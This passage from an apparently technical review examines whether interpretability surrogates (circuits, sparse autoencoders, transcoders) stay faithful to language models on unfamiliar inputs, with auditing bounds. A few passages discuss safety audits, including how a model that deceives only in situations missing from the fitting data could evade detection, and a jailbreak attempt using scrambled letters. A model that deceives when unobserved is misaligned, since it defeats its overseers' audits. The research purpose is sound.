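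Large models do have the low-dimensional structure that makes projection attractive. *Loki* (2024) studied 11 language models, the largest with at least 70 billion parameters, and found that their attention keys consistently occupy fewer dimensions than the network provides. Engineers use this to save memory, and their results suggest that the choice of fitting data matters only moderately. *Eigen Attention* (2024) chose the directions to keep in a 7-billion-parameter model using either web text or instructions, and accuracy on standard tasks was similar. *RACE* (2026) usually got the best results by choosing directions from the same data as the test task, but most differences were below 6%.

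These figures are only limited evidence that readable surrogates match the original model, because they measure how well the compressed model performs, not whether it gives the same answers as the original. The compression is also mild. *Eigen Attention* reports results with 60% of the original memory for keys and values, which is far more than anyone could inspect on a plot.

Small transformers can also yield surrogates that still match them on longer inputs. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) rewrote trained networks as short programs. The program for a language with one type of bracket, nested at most four levels deep, has four lines. It computes the proportions of opening and closing brackets so far and allows the sentence to end only when they are equal. The researchers counted a program as successful if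 it matched the network's predictions at every scored position in at least 90% of sentences.

The networks had trained on inputs of fewer than 50 symbols, and the programs extracted from them matched their behavior on inputs of up to 150. But the extraction procedure also used inputs of up to 150 symbols, so the longer lengths were new only to the networks. Where a network had learned to handle longer inputs, extraction worked for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of 14 formal languages. It failed for the networks that could not handle longer inputs. Huang and colleagues leave open whether the method can work on language models, which might contain short programs for individual tasks.

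In later work, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025, *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*) studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used sparse autoencoders to find features of its attention, then described these features by rules such as "if a Canadian city appears earlier and the current word is 'speaks', promote 'English'". About 100 such rules described most features well. They evaluated the rules on sequences from the training data, not on new kinds of input as in the earlier test. They also found cases where a second word cancels a rule, as "Montreal" might in this example. Such a word appears in only a small share of the texts that match the rule, so a list without the cancelling rules would score well on ordinary text but make errors on a collection of texts about Montreal.

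### Circuits on new kinds of prompt

The closest equivalent of the bracket test in larger models is a test of circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe perform a particular task. Researchers keep the circuit running and replace the activity of the rest of the network, for example with averages over many prompts. This produces a simplified copy of the network, and its fitting distribution is the set of prompts used to find the circuit.

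The best-known circuit, in GPT-2 small, completes sentences like "After Anna and Tom arrived, Tom handed the keys to" with "Anna". According to the standard account, it finds the names, discards the repeated one and returns the other. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) added sentences that also repeat the recipient's name. Under the standard account, the circuit should fail on these sentences because both names are repeated. The paper measured the difference between the log-probabilities of the correct and wrong names.

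| Mentions of the correct name | Full model | Circuit | Circuit divided by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

With three mentions, these gaps correspond to odds of about 3 to 1 for the full model and 24 to 1 for the circuit. As with one-hot attention, the simplified network does better than the original. This is because, for the test, researchers had removed every path carrying information about names to the parts that detect repetition, except the path from the second mention of the wrong name. The circuit therefore always suppressed the wrong name, while the full model could suppress either of two repeated names.

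Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran a broader test on GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They wrote variants of four tasks that differed in grammar, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs, both circuits worked on each other's prompts. In 86 pairs, only one circuit worked on the other's prompts, and in 7 neither did. Any drop larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so the 93 pairs with at least one failure include mild cases as well as severe ones. In one of the largest drops, a Qwen2.5-7B circuit for recalling the first item in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 when the question was about the eighth item.

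Adding the missing kind of prompt to the fitting data can make a circuit more faithful on those prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit found on arithmetic alone had a faithfulness score of −0.17 on a task about which object is in which box. A circuit of the same size, found on an equal mixture of the two tasks, scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the box task. The second circuit combines parts of two separate mechanisms, which makes it harder to read as a single explanation.

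A circuit can still work well on inputs that differ from those used to find it. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used words of different frequencies to find circuits for copying a sequence in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Circuits found with rare and common words contained different connections but worked about equally well on each other's prompts. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. Changing word frequency resembles the seen-structure test in the bracket language, which puts new symbols in a familiar pattern. The variants that Rai and colleagues tested often changed the pattern as well, though circuits worked in both directions for all nine of their sequence-copying pairs.

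A circuit can also misrepresent the network on prompts of the usual kind that the network gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested four circuits for the two-name task and separated the prompts that GPT-2 small answers correctly from those it doesn't. With the rest of the network set to average values, the circuits agreed with the model on 97.3% to 99.5% of its correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. Because there are only two candidate names, a circuit that disagreed with an error gave the right answer.

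Errors are rare on this task, making up 0.9% of prompts in one test set. The original hand-built circuit matched 99.5% of the model's correct answers and 15.2% of its errors, so at those rates it would agree with the model on 98.8% of such prompts. If a new set of prompts caused errors 30% of the time and the two rates stayed the same, agreement would be 74%.

The evidence from larger models is more mixed. A circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of the full model's correct answers to hard science questions and 54.4% of its wrong ones, although 38% of the examples used to find the circuit were errors. For Llama-3.1 8B, close calls explain much of the gap between agreement on correct and wrong answers. When the comparison was limited to questions with similar margins between the two best options, agreement on correct answers fell from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9%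 for wrong answers. On the two-name task, the gap remained after the same adjustment.

Zhang and colleagues then added omitted parts of GPT-2 small back to the hand-built circuit, looking for those that reproduced the model's mistakes. With 63 additions, the circuit's agreement with the model on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1% on new prompts, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The original search had left these parts out because they contributed little to success on the task.

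The same omission could undermine a safety audit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, raises the question of whether a model can be called safe because researchers found no "deception circuits" in a simplified version of it. If the model deceives only in situations missing from the fitting data, the simplification may have removed the relevant parts for the same reason the projection removed the deep bracket levels.

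## Sparse replacement layers in language models

A sparse replacement layer is a component that researchers substitute for a layer of a language model. It is much wider than the original layer, but only a few of its parts are active at a time, and researchers read those parts as a description of what the model computes. The replacement can reproduce the original layer's output on familiar text through a different calculation, so the two may give different results on unfamiliar text.

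### Autoencoders and transcoders

At each layer, a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers, called activations. Single numbers in the list are hard to interpret. The usual explanation, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review at length, is that networks store more features than they have numbers, so the features overlap. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them in three steps:

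1. An encoder computes a score for each of thousands of candidate features from the activations h.
2. It sets the low scores to zero, which usually leaves between a few dozen and a few hundred active features. Call the resulting list z.
3. A decoder multiplies each active feature's score by a fixed direction and adds up the results: ĥ = Wz + b.

Training minimises the difference between ĥ and h, usually with a penalty or limit on how many features are active. People then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

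A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it takes the input of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately) and predicts the MLP's output. It is a surrogate for the MLP because it approximates the MLP's computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes activations.

In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. The predicted output of the MLP in layer ℓ is

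ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_k→ℓ · a_k, summed over the layers k = 1, …, ℓ

where a_k lists the active features that read from layer k. This shortens explanations, because models often repeat the same feature in layer after layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give the example of a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for Copenhagen's partner. With a separate transcoder for each layer, one path ran through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer.

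Good reconstruction does not prove that an autoencoder has found the features the network uses. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features, and the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Researchers also usually measure fidelity on text similar to the training data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for instance, evaluates its autoencoders on a billion tokens from the training distribution.

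### The full replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic trained cross-layer transcoders for a small 18-layer language model and for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their full replacement model replaces every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and leaves the attention layers unchanged. The largest version for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of the test prompts.

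The 50% figure comes only from prompts where the original model was right and its confidence was below 80%. Agreement would probably be higher on the easy tokens this selection left out. It might be lower on the original model's mistakes, which the circuits for the two-name task mostly failed to reproduce. The figure is therefore not an estimate for ordinary text. It also does not apply to Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose largest transcoder had an average reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

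Small errors compound across layers. If each of the small model's 17 MLP replacements independently preserved the top prediction 96% of the time, all 17 together would preserve it only 50% of the time. The transcoder's errors in earlier layers also alter the activations that later layers receive. Because it was trained on activations from the original model, even a familiar prompt gives it off-distribution inputs in the replacement model.

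### An exact match on one prompt

To explain a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a second version, the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation layers and every MLP output. They then fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at these values and add the transcoder's error back at each layer and token. For an MLP f, a transcoder g and the MLP's input x_p on this prompt, the corrected output is

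g(x) + [f(x_p) − g(x_p)]

When x = x_p, the two g terms cancel and leave f(x_p). The local model therefore matches the original exactly on its own prompt, however inaccurate the transcoder is. Even a transcoder that always returned zero would give an exact match, because the error term would equal f(x_p).

Suppose the original layer computes f(x) = |x|, the transcoder computes g(x) = x, and a prompt gives x = −1. The error term is 1 − (−1) = 2, so the corrected output is −1 + 2 = 1, which matches the original layer's. If another prompt gives x = −2, the original layer returns 2, but the transcoder with the same error term returns −2 + 2 = 0. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it further away.

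The fixed attention patterns also limit what the local model can explain. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", the explanation of Claude 3.5 Haiku's prediction shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why Haiku attended to that word. A reader therefore cannot use the explanation to predict which name Haiku would choose if the text contained two aunts.

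Ameisen and colleagues ran a better test of the local model by altering its features, making the corresponding change in the original model, and comparing the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately but had larger errors in the size of the effects.

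The error terms can also reveal when the transcoder is failing on an input. The researchers display them as separate nodes in the attribution graph, a diagram of how active features influence each other and the output. In one example, someone uses scrambled letters to ask Claude 3.5 Haiku for password-stealing code, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal. Ameisen and colleagues attribute this to the prompt being unlike the transcoder's training data. A simplified diagram that omits the error nodes would hide the failure.

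### A transcoder that memorises a data point

Small error terms do not rule out a wrong mechanism. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, demonstrated this with a layer that returns the absolute value of each of its inputs. Two ReLU units per input compute it exactly:

y_i = max(0, x_i) + max(0, −x_i)

In the basic training data, each input is zero or, with some fixed probability, a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns almost exactly the two units above. Olah then replaced a share of the data with copies of one point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). With a share of 5%, the transcoder learned an additional feature that the layer does not have:

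y += p · max(0, λ(p · x) − b)

The term p · x adds up the first three inputs. When the sum is large enough, the feature switches on and writes its activation to each of the first three outputs. The transcoder has memorised p, although the layer processes p like any other input.

This shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty because it handles p with one active feature instead of the three that the correct solution needs. If each active feature adds s to the penalty and p makes up a share r of the data, memorising p lowers the average penalty per example by 2rs. This agrees with Olah's finding that the product of repetition and sparsity pressure determines whether such features form.

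A smaller example shows what happens on other inputs. Suppose each input has three coordinates, none of them negative, so the layer returns it unchanged. The fitting data contain p = (1, 1, 1) and points with at most one positive coordinate. The transcoder has a memorising feature with λ = 1 and b = 2, and three ordinary features such as max(0, x₁ − x₂/2 − x₃/2), each writing to one output. The ordinary features stay off at p, as in Olah's experiment, where the transcoder rotated such features away from the repeated point.

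| Input | In the fitting data? | Layer | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0, 0) | Yes | (0.7, 0, 0) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | Yes | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | No | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | No | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2) | No | (2, 2, 2) | (4, 4, 4) |

This transcoder has no error on its fitting data and never uses more than one feature at a time, so it gets the best possible score on both parts of the training objective. But it is badly wrong on the last three inputs, and no score calculated from the fitting data would show this.

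### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare slopes. The Jacobian J of a layer is a table that gives the slope of every output with respect to every input. At p, the true layer's table for the first three inputs has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, because each output depends only on its own input. In the small example, the memorising feature makes all nine entries 1. The outputs agree perfectly, but six slopes are wrong. Jacobian matching adds a penalty for this:

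‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖², the sum of the squared differences between all entries

Calculating the full tables for a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. Multiplying both by a random vector and comparing the results takes far less, and gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but some ordinary features remained slightly rotated.

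Olah describes these results as very preliminary and lists several limits. A transcoder could improve its slope match artificially by adding barely active features with large weights, which change the slopes but add little to the sparsity penalty. A perfect match may also be undesirable in a real model, since overlapping features blur the true slopes. Because training compares slopes only at the fitting inputs, it would still miss a unit that first switches on elsewhere, like the extra unit in the radial basis function example.

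Transcoders for real language models match the slopes of the original MLPs poorly. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of a transcoder and an MLP in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, and found a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron of the original MLP. The other features alone reached only about 0.05.

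Those other features also depended more on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with a million features each that differed only in their random starting values. About 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. An auditor who retrained a transcoder could therefore get a largely different list of features for the same network.

Reconstruction accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well a replacement layer preserved the model's behaviour. One replacement kept only the MLP's most active neurons and added a small trained correction. It reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than a transcoder did, but it kept the model's predictions closer to the original's. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but does not matter to the model's behaviour.

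### How cross-layer transcoders skip steps

Cross-layer transcoders can also fail because one feature can write to many layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) shows that they can represent a multi-step calculation as a sum of single-step ones.

The demonstration uses a hand-built network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer tests each pair, with units such as max(0, a − b − 1), and its second layer combines the results:

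output = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1)

where e, f, g and h are the four units of the first layer. A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reconstructed both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table in the first layer that recognised combinations of inputs and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer directly. Someone who read only the transcoder would think that the network calculates the final answer straight from the four inputs, when in fact it calculates it from the intermediate results. Separate transcoders for each layer recovered both steps.

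The sparsity penalty again encourages the shortcut, because it increases relatively little when an active feature writes to more layers. The penalty depends on the overall length of everything the feature writes. Writing with equal strength to 16 layers multiplies this length by √16 = 4, whereas 16 separate features, one per layer, would incur about 16 times the penalty of one.

The researchers and their readers mainly discussed whether this matters off distribution in a published exchange. One reader asked for inputs other than 1 and −1 on which the transcoder and the network gave different outputs, arguing that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The researchers liked the idea but replied that faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two methods of multiplication can agree on every pair of numbers and still be different methods.

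A hand-written, one-step shortcut for the final output adds up four terms: max(0, a − b + c − d − 3) and the three versions with a and b swapped, c and d swapped, or both. It agrees with the two-step network for all inputs between −1 and 1, including fractions, so testing values such as 0.5 would not reveal a difference. An auditor who only cares about inputs in that range could safely use the shortcut to predict the output, but it would still mislead someone who wanted to know what happens when a first-layer unit fails. Outside that range, the outputs can differ. At a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 1, the network returns 1 and the shortcut returns 0.

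Another reader wondered whether the result was due only to one transcoder missing one feature. The researchers answered that the training objective rewards such omissions, so they should be common. They suggested penalizing features separately for each layer they write to. A third reader had already tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model and saw little difference in the distribution of active features across layers.

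The evidence from real models is weaker, and the paper calls it preliminary. In GPT-2 small, a cross-layer transcoder often used more than three times as many features in the first layer as in later ones, while separate transcoders used similar numbers in every layer. The two kinds also gave different accounts of how Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after a list of verbs in the MIT software licence. According to the cross-layer transcoder, the model looks up a memorised text, while according to the separate transcoders it also uses general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were also active on an invented licence.

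The two accounts suggest different behaviour on unfamiliar licences. The cross-layer account could be right here, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism. But strengthening or weakening the verb features also changed the model's output on the invented licence, which is some evidence for the general mechanism.

### A certificate and its assumption

These examples raise the question of how an auditor could put a limit on the harm a sparse component does. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, offer a certificate for sparse autoencoders. They replace a language model's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, let the rest of the model run as usual, and measure three quantities on fresh text:

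- the proxy risk R̂, which is the average prediction loss of the altered model when it may use only features that appeared in an earlier calibration text
- the reconstruction gap ε̂, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted autoencoder
- the support mismatch η̂, the share of inputs that activate a feature absent from the calibration text

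With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the original model's true average loss R is then limited by

R ≤ R̂ + ε̂ + Δ · η̂ + 2Δ√(ln(3/δ)/2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ)/2N)

Here Δ is the largest possible difference between two losses, and N is the number of test sequences. The original model's loss can exceed the loss with the autoencoder by at most the gap. Restricting the autoencoder to calibrated features changes the loss only when a feature is missing, and then by at most Δ. The last two terms account for the limited sample. The Δ · η̂ term resembles the penalty m for inputs outside the support in the fidelity bound at the start.

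For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, with 10,000 sequences and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 7.9 bits per token (6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75). Reducing the calibration text to an eighth raised the mismatch from 0.3% to 24.7% and the limit to 12.1 bits, but hardly changed the proxy risk or the reconstruction gap.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it beats a model that guesses uniformly among all tokens. Three models passed this test with 2,000 to about 5,000 sequences of ordinary web text. The values are in bits per token, after smoothing to keep the loss finite.

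| Model | Original's loss | Loss with autoencoder | Certified limit | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

Beating uniform guessing is a low standard. At layer 30, the altered Llama model's most likely token matched the original's only 67% of the time. At layer 20 the figure was 36%, yet the certificate could still become informative with enough data. From layer 4 to layer 16, no amount of data would have been enough. Agreement was low partly because the test kept 64 active features, while the Llama autoencoder had been trained to use 192.

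The certificate also gives an upper limit on the original model's loss, but an auditor can get a tighter limit without an autoencoder. For the same Llama model, that tighter limit was 5.59 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present the certificate as a way to find where an autoencoder loses information.

The certificate's main weakness for unfamiliar inputs is that its proof assumes the test sequences are independent samples from the same distribution as the inputs to which it will apply. A limit calculated on web text therefore does not cover a new kind of prompt, and it stays the same when such a prompt arrives. Even on familiar text, the limit applies to the average over inputs, not to any single input.

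Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also tested altered text, keeping the features from the clean calibration text. The certificates stayed informative when 15% of the tokens were replaced at random, but not when the tokens were entirely random. No predictor can beat uniform guessing on average when every token is drawn uniformly at random, so the certificate would fail there even with a perfect autoencoder. The researchers calculated each limit from 70,000 samples of the altered text itself, so an auditor without samples of the new inputs would have only the old limit.

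### Measurements on unfamiliar text

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse features help recognise harmful requests in unfamiliar forms. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The unfamiliar test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections. Some contained jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training) that were not in the training set. Others were harmless requests that mention harmful text, such as an instruction to repeat that text in capital letters.

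A plain linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Probes that used about 20 autoencoder features also did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but were distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the autoencoder probes to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because with only a few features they would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

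To test whether the autoencoder itself was losing information, they trained linear probes on its full reconstruction. The table shows the drop in AUC compared with a probe on the original activations.

| Autoencoder | Training prompts | Familiar test prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| Fine-tuned on conversations | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

For the standard autoencoder, the loss was about 27 times as large on unfamiliar prompts as on familiar ones. A test on held-out familiar prompts would have suggested that the reconstruction preserved practically everything relevant to harmful intent. Fine-tuning on conversations, which are closer to the test prompts, reduced the loss on unfamiliar prompts only slightly.

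The plain probes had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers had already used autoencoder features to find and remove accidental patterns in the training data, such as question marks that appeared only in the harmless prompts. Without this cleaning, the plain probes might have learned those patterns. Smith and colleagues caution that harmful intent may not correspond to a few simple features, in which case even an ideal autoencoder might do badly on this task. After this and similar results elsewhere, the team lowered the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders.

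Results were more mixed on another task, detecting whether a question can be answered from the information given. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) selected features for this task on one dataset and tested them on four others. Some features did little better than chance on the new data, while others beat plain probes, whose own results also varied widely. A feature's score on the first dataset therefore did not reliably predict whether it would transfer.

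### Why a dictionary stops fitting

Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, offer a geometric explanation for the loss of fidelity. A model's activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and an autoencoder or transcoder learns the directions that matter in its fitting text. New text can rotate them. The researchers measure the mismatch as

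gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

where each Π is a matrix that projects activations onto one of the two sets of directions. They proved that the avoidable loss from projecting the new activations onto the dictionary's directions lies between two multiples of the squared gap.

In the simplest case, the activations vary along a single direction and the dictionary contains only that direction. If new text rotates the activations by an angle θ, the dictionary misses a share sin²θ of their average squared length, which is 0.8% for a rotation of 5 degrees and 25% for 30 degrees. Similarly, a projection in the bracket-language experiments failed because it discarded directions that mattered only for unfamiliar sentences.

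Lim and colleagues tested dictionaries on web text written after the models were trained, on financial filings, and on prompts designed to cause false statements. They repaired the dictionaries by rotating them towards the new activations and then refitting them. The encoder is left unchanged, so the same features are active as before. The repair needs about 2,000 activation vectors from the new text and takes less than three seconds for the two smaller models. With a transcoder in GPT-2 small, it reduced the change in prediction loss from 0.028 to 0.017 on recent web text, from 0.020 to 0.001 on financial filings, and from 0.047 to 0.001 on the misleading prompts. These figures measure how much error the repair removed, not how far fidelity had fallen from its level on the fitting text.

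The improvement was much smaller for a public autoencoder in Llama-3.1-8B, where the change in loss fell only from 0.065 to 0.060. Correct geometry is also not enough, because rotating the GPT-2 dictionary without refitting it eliminated the gap but lowered a score for how much the top features matter to the output from 0.74 to 0.44.

An outdated dictionary can also reverse an explanation. On one prompt that GPT-2 completes with "American", Lim and colleagues calculated how much three active features together favoured nationality words over unrelated words. With the original dictionary the total was −0.55, so the features seemed to work against the answer, and a reader would have had no obvious reason to doubt this. After the repair, the same features with the same activations totalled +1.39.

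### Use in safety assessments

Anthropic has used such tools in its published safety assessments. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights September 25* (2025) credits Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* with introducing audits based on a model's internal mechanisms. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports experimenting with attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as part of its alignment assessment. The card's abstract gives no fidelity figures for these methods, on familiar or unfamiliar prompts.

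The web page *White-Box Interpretability* describes an autoencoder fitted about two thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic assessed in April 2026. Anthropic used slopes to estimate which features influenced the model's behaviour. The features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

Alignment assessments often put a model in unusual situations on purpose, so an autoencoder's score on ordinary text may be a poor guide to its fidelity there. Assessors have the audit prompts and the original model, so they could run the model on those prompts with and without the autoencoder's reconstruction and publish the difference in its predictions alongside the features they found. This difference would matter most when an assessment reports that a worrying feature was inactive. In the DeepMind experiment,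 the reconstruction lost some of the information about harmful intent specifically on prompts that disguised it in new ways.

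## Detecting inputs outside a surrogate's range

A surrogate can fail without warning on new inputs. An auditor can check for this by running the surrogate and the network on the same inputs, which measures fidelity directly but requires access to the network and realistic inputs. Another method is to measure how far the new inputs lie from the surrogate's fitting data. This requires only the fitting data, but a surrogate can be badly wrong on inputs near that data and right on inputs far from it.

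### Comparing the two models on new inputs

The auditor draws n inputs at random from the deployment distribution, runs both models on each and counts the disagreements. If the models disagree on a share p of such inputs, the probability of finding no disagreement in n queries is

(1 − p)^n ≈ exp(−pn)

If a surrogate and its network disagree on a fraction p of inputs, the chance of finding no disagreement in n independent random queries falls to 5% when pn is about 3. An auditor who finds no disagreement can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for 3,000 queries. A single disagreement among the 3,000 would raise this limit to about 0.16%. Lowering it to 0.001% would take 300,000 queries without any disagreement.

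Comparing the surrogate with the network takes one run of each per input. A network in use already runs on every input, and most surrogates need little compute. The operator could therefore show the gap between the two outputs next to each explanation, which would reveal individual failures as well as limit their rate.

The result depends on what counts as a disagreement. Comparing class labels is too coarse. At x = 20, the sum of Gaussian bumps matched the network's label but reproduced almost none of its confidence. Counting any gap above 10 percentage points as a disagreement would catch this. The fidelity loss, which is the average squared gap, is harder to bound than a disagreement rate. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, 3,000 queries guarantee with 95% confidence only that the true loss is at most 0.022 above the measured loss. Even if the measured loss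 were zero, the typical gap could be as large as 15 percentage points.

Queries from the fitting distribution do not count towards this limit, however many there are. In the credit example from Marton and colleagues, testing the decision tree on a million more artificial clients would have given a more precise measure of its fidelity on artificial ones, but would not have shown how poorly it matched the network on real ones. If 1% of real inputs are of a kind the fitting distribution never produces, 3,000 queries from that distribution will include none of them, while 3,000 from deployment will include about 30.

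Rare groups are the main weakness, as those 30 queries also show. Even if the models agree on all 30, the upper limit on the disagreement rate within the group is about 10%. The limit also applies only to the distribution that the auditor sampled, so a limit calculated from last year's loan applications isn't guaranteed to hold for next year's.

### Auditing explanations without querying the network

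The examiner in the credit example could query the network but had no data on real clients. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies the opposite situation. An auditor, such as a group of rejected job applicants, has a random sample of real cases with the model's decision and explanation for each, but cannot query the model on anything else.

In their framework, an explanation for an input x consists of a region R around x and a simple classifier g that imitates the model inside it. They define three quantities:

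- the local loss, which is the share of real inputs in R on which g and the model give different classes
- the local mass, which is the share of all real inputs that fall in R
- the locality λ, which is the smallest local mass of any explanation

The auditor wants to know how many explanations are bad, meaning that their local loss is at least some threshold γ. The auditor can check an explanation only by seeing how well it predicts the decisions for other people in its region. If the region contains 1% of people, a sample of 1,000 includes about ten people from it. If the region contains one person in a billion, the sample almost certainly includes nobody else from it.

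Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that a sample of roughly

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ · γ² · ε₁²)

cases is enough, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Here ε₁ is the permitted relative error in the threshold and ε₂ the permitted error in the estimated share of bad explanations. With λ = 0.01 and the other three values at 0.1, this comes to about a million cases.

They also proved a lower bound. Let ε be the larger of ε₁ and ε₂. For any auditing method, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate falls outside the permitted range at least a third of the time if the sample has no more than

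1/(2592 · λ^(1 − 8ε))

cases. The proof requires small tolerances (below 1/48), a γ below 1/3 and a λ below ε₂².

The share of the data that an explanation covers, λ, can be very small, depending on the number of features d. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three concentric spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that applies within a ball either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 3^(1−d), the lower bound on the number of cases is 3 for 10 features, about 84,000 for 20 and about 2 billion for 30.

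These figures only indicate the scale, because they combine two separate results. The spheres theorem covers linear explanations, while the lower bound's hard case uses constant predictions inside boxes. The lower bound also describes the worst case, and for 10 features it rules out almost nothing. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider Anchors rules auditable on tables with few features, but not on images.

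They conclude that auditors need more access to the model. An auditor with permission to query it could generate 3,000 inputs inside one explanation's region and put an upper bound of 0.1% on the local disagreement rate. But the generated inputs would have to resemble the real ones in that region, which LIME's sampler already struggles to achieve. The explanation would also have to state the region it covers, which LIME's weights don't do.

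### Alarms based on distance

If the network is slow to run or unavailable, the auditor can still check whether the surrogate had any fitting data near a new input. For a surrogate made of Gaussian bumps, Lohninger proposed an index in 1993 that needs almost no extra computation:

index(x) = 1 − (largest activation of any bump at x)

The index is 0 at a centre and approaches 1 far from all centres. In the five-bump example, it is 0.22 at x = 3.5, 0.63 at x = 5 and 0.98 at x = 6. The index works only for kernels that decrease steadily with distance, so it cannot be used with a thin-plate spline, whose kernel grows with distance.

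Scherding, Rigas and colleagues (2023), in *RONAALP*, therefore replaced the activation with the distance itself. Their surrogate stands in for a slow physics library, not a neural network, and supplies the properties of hot gas in simulations of hypersonic flight. An encoder reduces each gas state to two numbers, and radial basis functions predict the library's outputs from them. The program flags a state if

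distance to the nearest centre > average distance from a centre to its k nearest neighbouring centres

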